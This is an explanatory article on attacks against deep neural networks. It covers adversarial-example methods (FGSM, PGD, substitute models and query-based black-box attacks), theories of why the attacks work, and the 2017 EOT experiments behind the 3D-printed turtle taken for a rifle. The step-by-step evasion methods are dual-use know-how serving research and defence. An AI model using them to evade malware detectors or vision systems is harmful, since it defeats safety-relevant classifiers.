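# Attacks on deep neural networks: adversarial objects, model inversion and trojans

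## Neural networks, gradients and the attacker's access

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A training procedure sets the weights by working through example data and correcting errors. Such networks recognise faces, sort photographs and flag malicious files, and they can be very accurate on ordinary data, but this accuracy does not reveal their weaknesses. An attacker can alter a photograph too slightly for a person to notice and still get a confident wrong answer. An attacker can also use a network's answers to reconstruct private data from its training set, or add altered examples to that set so that the network later misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them. It has roots in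 spam filtering and malware detection, where opponents had always adapted to the filter, and it became a large field after 2013, when researchers found that the best image networks were also vulnerable.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "stop sign". The photograph goes in as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total, here scaled to between 0 and 1. The network's first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same to the results, and so on, sometimes through dozens of layers. The last layer produces one raw score per class. A formula then converts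 the raw scores into confidence scores, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the class with the highest confidence score is the network's answer.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For one labelled picture, the usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the confidence score of the correct class. It is close to zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch of pictures, and repeats.

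The loss also depends on the picture, so the same calculation gives a slope for each of the 150,528 image values. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to increase it. Making a digital adversarial example requires very little beyond this, and finding the gradient for one picture takes about as much computation as that picture's share of a training step.

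### Where an attacker can reach

Anyone who can put a picture or an object in front of a classifier controls its input and can attack it with an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model misclassifies it although a person still sees what it is. The alteration is called the perturbation. Physical objects are harder to use because a camera views them from changing angles and in changing light. Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by optimising a perturbation for its average effect over many such views.

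An attacker can also use a trained model to reconstruct features or images of the people or things in its training data. This is called model inversion, and in the simplest case it needs only the confidence scores that the model returns. An attacker who can reach the training data or the weights can plant a trojan, which many papers call a backdoor. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, object or phrase, called the trigger. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, classes trojans as data poisoning, the corruption of training data, and calls attacks on the input evasion.

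Whether any of this is a danger depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, from a 2013 conference) describes one for malware detectors. The attacker wants to get one malicious file past the detector. The attacker's knowledge can range from everything (training set, features, type of model and trained weights) to only the detector's verdicts on files the attacker chooses. The attacker can edit the file but not the training data, and the edited malware must still work.

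Later writers mostly reduce the attacker's knowledge to two terms. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Because much of what a black-box attacker can do depends on how much the model returns, *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) separates attacks that need the model's scores from attacks that need only its decision. White-box access is the normal situation for a model whose weights anyone can download.

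Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose, which is harder when there are a thousand classes.

### Computing an adversarial example

Biggio and colleagues wrote their attack as an optimisation problem. Their filter computes a number $g(x)$ for each file $x$ and flags the file when the number is positive. Starting from a malicious file $x^0$, the attacker looks for

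$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ measures how much the attacker has changed. The attacker could stop as soon as $g$ drops below zero, but a small shift of the filter's threshold would undo such a narrow escape, so the attack keeps going and tries for a confident mistake. The algorithm is short. Compute the gradient of $g$ at the current file, take a step against it, and if the result has strayed further than $d_{\max}$ from the original, pull it back to the edge of the permitted region. Repeat until $g$ stops falling.

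Biggio and colleagues tried this on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. Their filters counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, whereas adding one is easy, so they allowed the attacker only to raise counts. With the filters set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, five to ten added keywords were nearly always enough to get past a linear support vector machine, an older type of classifier that draws a flat boundary between two classes. Neural networks resisted the attack much better at first, partly because their output was almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. When they added a term that moved the file towards regions with many legitimate files, the attack got past the neural networks too.

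In the same year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked deep image classifiers and put the problem the other way round. They fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. For an image $x$ of $n$ values, a classifier $C$ and a chosen wrong class $l$, the task is to find $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x - x'\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x') = l, \;\; x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

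The last condition keeps every value a legal pixel value. The condition $C(x') = l$ is awkward, because a class label jumps from one value to another and has no useful slope. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, sets out the way round this. Szegedy's team replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised

$$c \cdot \|x - x'\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_l(x'),$$

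where $\text{loss}_l$ is small when the network answers $l$. The constant $c$ sets the price of distortion. Too high a price and the image barely moves and keeps its correct label; too low and the attack succeeds with more damage to the picture than it needed. A search over $c$ finds the value that yields an adversarial example at the smallest distance. For each $c$ they ran L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses gradients together with a rough estimate of curvature.

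On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people could not tell some of the resulting pictures from the originals. Random changes of similar size did not fool the networks in the same way. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recounts the team's finding that random sampling around a picture was an inefficient way to find adversarial examples, which are sparse in so large a space. The most surprising result was that an image made to fool one network often fooled others that had a different design or had been trained on different pictures, a tendency called transfer.

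L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\epsilon$ the most that any one image value may change. The formula uses only the sign of each slope. Because the limit applies to each value separately, an attacker who wants the largest effect should change every value by the full $\epsilon$, raising it where the slope is positive and lowering it where the slope is negative.

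A linear classifier shows why small changes to an image can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 image values by a weight and adds up the results, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker may change each value by 0.01, which is two or three steps on the 256-step scale of a digital image. To increase the score the most, the attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change then adds $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ to the score, for a total of $0.0001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 15$. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of the total then grows only with the square root of the number of values, and is about $0.0001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.04$.

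Both perturbations change every value by the same amount, but one moves the score almost 400 times as far as the other. If the classifier has two classes and converts its score to a confidence with the usual logistic function, a shift of 15 multiplies the odds by about three million, and a shift of 0.04 multiplies them by 1.04. In general, the worst-case shift is $\epsilon m n$, for $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, so it grows with the number of values while the change to each value stays the same. A network can therefore work reliably with a noisy camera and still be fooled by an attack that changes the values no more than the noise does.

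Real networks are not linear, but the single step works on them surprisingly often. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.25$ and drove a maxout network, a type of neural network, to an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at $\epsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A change of 0.25 is clearly visible, but people can still read the digits easily because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. The evidence for invisible changes comes from photographs. The team changed an answer from GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

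The gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it, so one long step can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. The iterated form takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the usual version, projected gradient descent, as

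$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the picture back whenever a value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original. Apart from the sign function this is very close to the loop in the 2013 malware attack. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the chosen wrong class in place of $y$ and steps downhill instead of up. Stevinson and colleagues ran 50 steps from each of five starting points, a modest amount of computing.

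### Attacks without the weights

An attacker with black-box access cannot compute any of these gradients directly. One workaround is to train a substitute, or surrogate, model that imitates the target, attack the substitute with full white-box methods, and rely on those attacks transferring to the target. Biggio and colleagues also tested this. Their attacker collected 100 PDF files, a fifth the size of the target's training set, used the target to label them, and trained a copy on those labels. Without the extra term, attacks built on the copy evaded the real filter only slightly less often than attacks built with perfect knowledge. Keeping the weights secret gave the defender little protection, at least for a filter with about a hundred features whose meaning the attacker knew.

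The other way is to estimate the gradient from the target's outputs. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can raise one image value by a small amount $h$, query the model, lower the original value by $h$, query again, and divide the difference between the two scores by $2h$ to estimate the slope for that value. Estimating all 150,528 slopes would take about 301,000 queries for a single step, so practical attacks estimate the slopes of a few values at a time, or along random directions. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) cites an early method of this kind, ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which doesn't use a substitute model.

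When the model returns only its decision, small changes to the input usually don't change the answer, so they don't reveal the gradient. Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge published an attack for this case in 2018. It starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and moves step by step towards the original, keeping only the moves that preserve the wrong answer. All such methods need many queries, and an operator who watches for thousands of near-identical pictures has some chance of catching the attacker. A substitute model needs far fewer queries, or none if suitable data are available, but the attack then works only if inputs that fool the substitute transfer to the target model.

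### Why adversarial examples exist

Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that, after more than ten years, there is still no generally accepted explanation for adversarial examples. Two explanations have shaped most of the discussion.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason as the linear example, where the effects of many small changes add up. In their account, designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easy to train, and a nearly linear function of many thousands of inputs is bound to be sensitive to many small changes that all push its output the same way. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting.

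Their first evidence was the success of a one-step attack that assumes linearity. They also moved single images step by step along the attack direction and found that the raw scores changed almost linearly and that the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. If so, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and an attack on one model has a fair chance of falling in the corresponding region of another. To test this, they compared the mistakes of different kinds of model. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which is much less linear because it responds only near points it has learned. The team conceded that linearity did not explain every mistake.

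*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false. A network built from the common "replace negatives with zero" function is linear only within separate regions of its input space, and the paper traced exactly where one region ends and the next begins. A picture and its adversarial version turned out to lie in different regions, and the attack direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. This seems to refute the assumption as stated. But many small pushes can still add up as long as most slopes keep their sign along the way, and crossing a boundary does not have to reverse them.

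What the linear account leaves open is why the sensitive directions should mean nothing to a person, and why independently trained networks should share them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the answer in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$:

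$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary inputs, but becomes misleading when an attacker makes small changes to them. It might be a faint pattern in the texture of fur that distinguishes cats from dogs in photographs, but can be reversed by changes too small to see. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears over the faint pattern.

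The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trains a network on labels that look wrong. The researchers chose another class for each picture in CIFAR-10, added a small perturbation that made a standard network assign the picture to that class, and relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. So the perturbations contained information that helps a network recognise the classes in ordinary photographs.

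Gabriel Goh found that a little of the visible content had leaked into the new labels. In a stricter version of the experiment, a fixed rule determined the new class from the old one, so everything a person could see in the picture pointed to the wrong answer for the test, and a leak could only have lowered the result. The new network still scored 43.7%, which is lower than the earlier result but more convincing.

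On this account, attacks transfer between models because models that learn from similar data pick up the same brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures and found that the designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by attacks transferred from the original network.

A companion experiment has held up less well. The researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that a robust network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network had some resistance to attack, which suggested that vulnerability lies in the data and not in the method of training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per value. A network trained directly on adversarial examples, a defence called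 adversarial training, kept 61.6% accuracy under attack, while the network trained on the rebuilt pictures kept 2.0%. They attribute this to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt pictures. That explanation is consistent with the theory but makes the experiment weaker evidence for it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and concludes that it cannot.

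Since 2025, researchers have studied how features are represented inside the network. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but networks appear to represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Because of the overlap, activating one feature slightly activates its neighbours. This interference stays small on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once. But an attacker can nudge many overlapping features together, and their small contributions add up in the feature that decides the class, much as the pixel changes add up in the linear example.

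Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy models that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both. Nobody yet knows how to control superposition in a real network, so for ResNet-18, a standard image network, they could show only that adversarially trained versions had less superposition by an indirect measure. Stevinson and colleagues built small networks in which they could calculate the ideal attack from the overlaps between features. The attacks that gradient descent found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The rate at which attacks transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' feature arrangements converged. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial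 examples, not that it is necessary.

The newer and older accounts can both be true. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines them, arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the network, so they overlap less. In a synthetic dataset where the experimenters had chosen in advance which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. The same check isn't possible for photographs, because nobody knows in advance which of their features are robust.

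The feature account does not explain some adversarial examples, which also do not transfer between networks as it would usually predict. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, citing Preetum Nakkiran, who had built examples that carried no useful features and from which a new network learned nothing. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. To find these bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how much the perturbations also changed the copies' answers. A sizeable share of small perturbations produced bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited features the copies shared. The method assumes that such copies learn nearly the same thing, and Crawford and colleagues add that real cases probably lie on a spectrum between bugs and shared features.

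After mild random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label. Of the examples built not to transfer, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to the correct class. Because these bugs do not transfer, they are of little use to an attacker who works through a substitute model. They are probably also of little use for fooling a camera with a physical object, since the object's angle and apparent colour will vary at least slightly.

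## The 3D-printed turtle and baseball of 2017

An attacker who edits a digital file can control every pixel that reaches the classifier, but has less control over the image when a camera photographs a physical object. Until 2016, nobody had tested whether the tiny perturbations that fool deep image networks would still work after being photographed.

### Printed photographs and changing viewpoints

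In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs, printed them beside the originals on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a phone. They then gave the results to Inception v3, the network they had attacked. Codes in the corners of each sheet let their software straighten the photograph and cut out each picture at its original size. They held the phone roughly square to the page in ordinary indoor light and did not adapt the attack to the printer or the camera.

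Many of the attacks still worked after the pictures were printed and photographed. When each pixel value could change by up to 16 steps out of 255, the one-step fast gradient sign method cut the network's accuracy to 36.3% on the digital files and 36.4% on the photographs, so printing and photographing barely affected the attack. A many-step attack, aimed at the class that the network rated least likely, was far stronger on the files, cutting accuracy to 1.0%. But on the photographs accuracy was 60.0%, not far below the 71.1% for photographs of unaltered pictures. Each figure comes from about a hundred pictures. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the many-step attack depends on fine adjustments between exact pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy.

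They measured the loss with a destruction rate, defined as the share of adversarial pictures fooling the network as files that it classifies correctly after a transformation. Printing and photographing destroyed 12.5% of the one-step examples and 72.2% of the least-likely-class ones. They then tried simpler transformations on the computer. Changes of brightness and contrast had little effect on any of the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed as many as 80% to 90% of the many-step examples. They expected an attacker to do better by modelling the camera while building the example.

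Photographing a flat page head-on hardly tests a change of viewpoint, though, and there was already some evidence that viewpoint mattered. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) computed the smallest perturbation that would fool each of three ImageNet networks, then cropped the picture around the object and resized the crop before classifying it. Before cropping, the right class was among the network's top five answers for only about 1% of the perturbed pictures or fewer. After cropping, it was among them for 78% to 83%, close to the networks' accuracy without any attack. Their explanation is that training exposes a network to objects at many sizes and positions, so it can still recognise a dog that has been shifted, but training includes no shifted perturbations. The smallest perturbation that works is also the easiest to undo, since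 it only just crosses the boundary between two classes. When they gave every picture a perturbation of the same, barely visible size, cropping recovered 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested attacks on images of stop signs. Their main target was YOLO, a detector, which finds and labels the objects in a scene. They altered the images, letting the one-step attack change each pixel value by up to 51 on a 255-point scale, then printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. With a many-step attack, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs at half a metre, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At a metre and a half, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

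They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO detected the altered signs about as well as the unaltered ones. In one run it mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and got every other frame right. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over successive frames would therefore see the sign in time. They asked whether anyone could build adversarial examples that work under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, the subject might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

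The data do not fully support the paper's title. At a metre and a half, YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs too. For some signs altered to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier, the recognition rate fell with distance from 47% to 7%, while for unaltered signs it fell from 67% to 30%. Lu and colleagues attributed this to a coarser pattern that remained visible from further away. The only evidence on angle was one small laboratory test. The bigger gap is that every attack they tried had been built for a single view. The failure of such attacks when the camera moves does not show whether an attack built for a moving camera would fail, a question Lu and colleagues raised themselves.

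### Expectation Over Transformation

Athalye (2017) replied about a week later in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website, and agreed that the usual attacks were fragile. He had altered a picture of a tabby cat so that Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored "tabby cat" as the top label. When he optimised the perturbation over many random rescalings, it worked at all of the sizes he wanted. He then used the same method, EOT, with random rotations, shifts and noise added, and the resulting picture withstood those as well.

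For example, suppose an attacker can change two values in an object's surface pattern by $u$ and $v$, each at most 0.1 in either direction. From view A, the score of the attacker's target class changes by $3u - v$. From view B, it changes by $-u + 3v$.

An attacker who considers only view A raises the first value by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The score rises by $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$ in view A but falls by 0.4 in view B, so the attack is worse from B than if the object had been left unchanged. An attacker who considers both views maximises the average of the two scores, $u + v$, and therefore raises both values by 0.1. The score then rises by $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ in each view.

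Working from both sides halves the effect in view A. To get 0.4 in both views, the attacker would have to change each value by 0.2, so an object that must fool a camera from many angles will tend to need a more visible pattern. Fooling both views could also have been impossible. If view B's score were $-3u + v$, the exact opposite of view A's, the average would be zero whatever the attacker did. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a real network is like the first case, so someone had to test the attack on one.

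The general method has the same structure, with millions of possible views instead of two. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, start from the ordinary targeted attack, which looks for an input $x'$ near the original $x$ that maximises $\log P(l \mid x')$, where $P(l \mid x')$ is the network's confidence score for the chosen wrong class $l$. They then choose a distribution $T$ of transformations. Each transformation $t$ turns what the attacker makes into what the network receives, for example by rotating it, moving it further away and adding noise. The attacker now maximises the average over the distribution:

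$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(l \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \epsilon.$$

Because of the logarithm, the optimisation gains most from improving the views in which the attack is still failing. Raising the target's confidence from 0.01 to 0.1 in one view adds 2.3 to that view's term, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 in another adds only about 0.7.

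The distance $d$ also differs from the one in ordinary attacks, because it compares the altered and original objects as the camera would see them, after the transformation. As in the first attacks on deep networks, the team replaced the hard limit with a penalty:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[-\log P(l \mid t(x')) + \lambda \left\| \text{LAB}(t(x')) - \text{LAB}(t(x)) \right\|_2^2\right].$$

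LAB represents colours as three numbers so that equal distances correspond roughly to equally noticeable differences. The red, green and blue values in an ordinary image file lack this property, so a penalty based on them would be too large or too small for some changes. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily distortion is penalised, as $c$ did in those attacks. For the simulated objects, the team tried four values of $\lambda$, fixed in advance, on each combination of object and target.

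Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, but an attacker doesn't need to. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a random sample of views gives a usable estimate. One step of the algorithm goes like this:

1. Draw a fresh batch of transformations from $T$.
2. Apply each to the current $x'$ and run the results through the network.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $x'$ for each view, and average these gradients.
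4. Move $x'$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip any value that has left the legal range.

The process then repeats with new views, which are essential, as a comparison in the first version of the paper shows. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and Sutskever (2017) tried to make a cat pass for an oil filter at every zoom level from 1 to 5. An ordinary attack worked only at a zoom of 1. An attack on the five whole-number zoom levels together worked at those five but failed in between. Only the version that drew zoom levels at random from the entire range worked throughout it. An optimiser given the same few views at every step can exploit their peculiarities.

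### From a flat texture to a printed object

For a flat picture, the transformations are operations on an image, but a solid object needs one more stage. The attack changes only the object's texture, the flat colour image that a graphics program wraps around its shape. The network receives a picture of the wrapped object from some angle, so the attacker needs to know how each pixel of that picture depends on each value in the texture.

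In general a graphics program is a complicated thing to differentiate. But once the pose is fixed, the dependence is simple. Every pixel of the picture either shows the background or shows one particular spot on the object, and that spot takes its colour from a few neighbouring texture values in fixed proportions. A pixel might be 0.7 times one texture value plus 0.3 times the next. If $x$ is the list of all texture values, the whole picture is therefore

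$$Mx + b,$$

where each row of the matrix $M$ holds the proportions for one pixel, and $b$ supplies the background. Most entries of $M$ are zero, since a pixel depends on so few texture values, and the texture on the far side of the object gets nothing but zeros.

Backpropagation gives the slope of the loss for each pixel of the picture. Multiplying these slopes by $M$ transposed gives the slopes for the texture, because it distributes each pixel's slope among the texture values that produced the pixel, in the same proportions. If the slope at the pixel in the example above is 2, its two texture values receive 1.4 and 0.6. Athalye and colleagues used a standard graphics program to work out which texture values feed which pixels and built $M$ from that, so they never had to differentiate the program itself. Each new pose has its own $M$. The relation between angle and picture is far from linear,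 but this doesn't matter because the attacker isn't optimising the angle.

The commercial 3D printer produced visibly wrong colours, and the errors varied from one print to the next, so the team could not measure them once and correct for them. Instead, they included colour errors in the distribution used during the optimisation, multiplying the red, green and blue channels separately by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifting each by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. To account for lighting, they scaled the overall brightness by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and shifted it as well. They also added random noise for the camera, allowed any rotation of the object, and varied the plain background from nearly black to white.

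This model of a camera and a printer is crude, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge, but it does not need to be accurate. If a texture works across a much wider range of errors than will really occur, the real errors will probably fall within that range. As in the two-number case, a wider range of conditions leaves the attacker with either less effect in each or a more visible pattern. In the extreme case, no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

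### The experiments

All the experiments used the standard InceptionV3 classifier from Google's TensorFlow software. It correctly classifies 78.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the attackers had its weights. For each picture or object, they picked a wrong class at random as the target, which is a harder test than choosing a class that resembles the correct one.

The researchers began with flat pictures. They took the first 1,000 images in the ImageNet validation set and altered each one to make the network assign it to a randomly chosen target class. They then tested each altered picture under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, shifting, brightening and noise. On average, the network assigned the altered pictures to the target class 96.4% of the time and to the correct class 0.9% of the time. Under the same transformations, it classified the unaltered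 pictures correctly 70.0% of the time.

Simulated solid objects were harder. In the version published in 2018, the team tested 200 of them, each pairing a 3D model with a random target class, from 100 random viewpoints per object. The network chose the target class in 83.4% of views on average. Most objects worked from nearly every viewpoint, but a long tail did not, and in a smaller set reported in October 2017, the worst object never produced its target class.

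For the physical test they printed two objects in full colour, a turtle meant to pass for a rifle and a baseball meant to pass for an espresso. They also printed unaltered copies, and the classifier labelled these correctly in every photograph. (ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, and any of them counted as correct.) They then took 100 photographs of each altered object from various viewpoints:

| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
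|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

When the turtle was not classified as a rifle, the most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". The baseball's other labels included "coffee" and "bakery". The texture had apparently moved the picture into a group of related classes, rather than just over the nearest boundary into an arbitrary one, and a small change of angle changed which class in the group the classifier chose. For an attacker who wants a false alarm about weapons, "revolver" would work as well as "rifle", so the 82% understates the success.

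The paper went through three versions, and people sometimes mix up their figures. The first, from July 2017, has only flat pictures. The second, from 30 October 2017, introduced the turtle and the baseball and is the one the newspapers reported. It averaged 84.0% across 100 simulated objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues presented the final version, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It averaged 83.4% across 200 simulated objects. The results for the 1,000 flat pictures and for both printed objects are the same in the second and final versions.

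### How far the turtle answers the objection

Lu and colleagues had asked whether examples can be adversarial under most viewing conditions, and the turtle and baseball show fairly clearly that they can. Lu and colleagues had seen no need to worry because an attack might fool the classifier in a few frames, but a majority vote over all the frames would still give the correct label. The classifier labeled the turtle correctly in 2 of 100 photographs and the baseball in 10 of 100. A majority vote over those photographs would have returned "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball.

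However, Lu and colleagues' argument centred on distance, where the evidence against it is weaker. The distribution for the printed objects let the camera distance vary only from 2.5 to 3.0 in the graphics program's units, so the furthest viewpoint was 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. Lu and colleagues had varied the distance by a factor of three. The July experiment with the cat covered a fivefold zoom, and Athalye and Sutskever found that their printed pictures still fooled the classifier when viewed through a phone camera at several scales and angles, but they demonstrated this on video and gave no success rate. Nobody had shown a solid object that works both from across a street and from close up. Athalye and colleagues state that EOT guarantees nothing outside the chosen distribution.

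They had also attacked InceptionV3, which is an easier target than a detector on a car because it only has to label a picture with one main object in it. A detector has to find the object first, and it draws boxes of varying size and position to do so, which amounts to further random cropping. Some months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) filled part of this gap by reporting physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Lu, Sibai and Fabry were three of the four people who had written that there was no need to worry. They still found it surprising that such attacks were possible, and theirs needed large perturbations. Other groups were meanwhile working on patches and altered road signs.

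The turtle and the baseball are a very small sample, and their success rates differ by 23 percentage points, so a third object could plausibly have landed well outside that range. The photographs are also not a random sample of viewpoints. A caption in the October version describes the turtle's poses as randomly sampled, but a footnote in the published version does not call them random, because the photographers walked around the objects and moved them up and down. Even with random sampling, a result of 59 out of 100 would have an uncertainty of about ten points either way.

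The attack also needed white-box access. Athalye and colleagues say that many of their examples look identical to the originals but that others have noticeable perturbations. They define success as a person still being able to recognise the original class, and they expected that a more accurate printer would have let them use fainter patterns. Visible changes hardly matter for the turtle, since a person would still not mistake it for a rifle, but they might matter more to an attacker who had to get past a suspicious guard as well as a camera.

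### What the press made of it

The strongest claims came from LabSix, the student group behind the paper, whose post *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) announced a turtle that the network classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and a baseball that it classified as an espresso "at every angle". In the paper, the network made these errors in 82 of 100 photographs of the turtle and 59 of 100 photographs of the baseball. The paper's October version also uses the phrase "at every viewpoint" in the caption of its first picture, though a table a few pages later contradicts it. LabSix added that the objects still worked in front of realistic backgrounds, such as a baseball mitt for the baseball, but gave no success rate for this.

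The claim then spread through the press. Boing Boing's *Google's AI thinks this turtle is a rifle* (2017) repeated LabSix's sentence about every viewpoint. Vice, in *Researcher: ‘We Should Be Worried’ This Computer Thought a Turtle Was a Gun*, said the trick worked from any angle and for any target the team chose, then discussed speed-limit signs and airport luggage scanners. The point of the work was that the team altered the object and left the photographs untouched, but Vanian (2017), in the Fortune article *Why Google’s Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle*, described an algorithm that altered a photo of a turtle. The headlines about "Google's AI" were accurate only in that Google designed InceptionV3, since the team attacked a research model that anyone could download and not a Google service.

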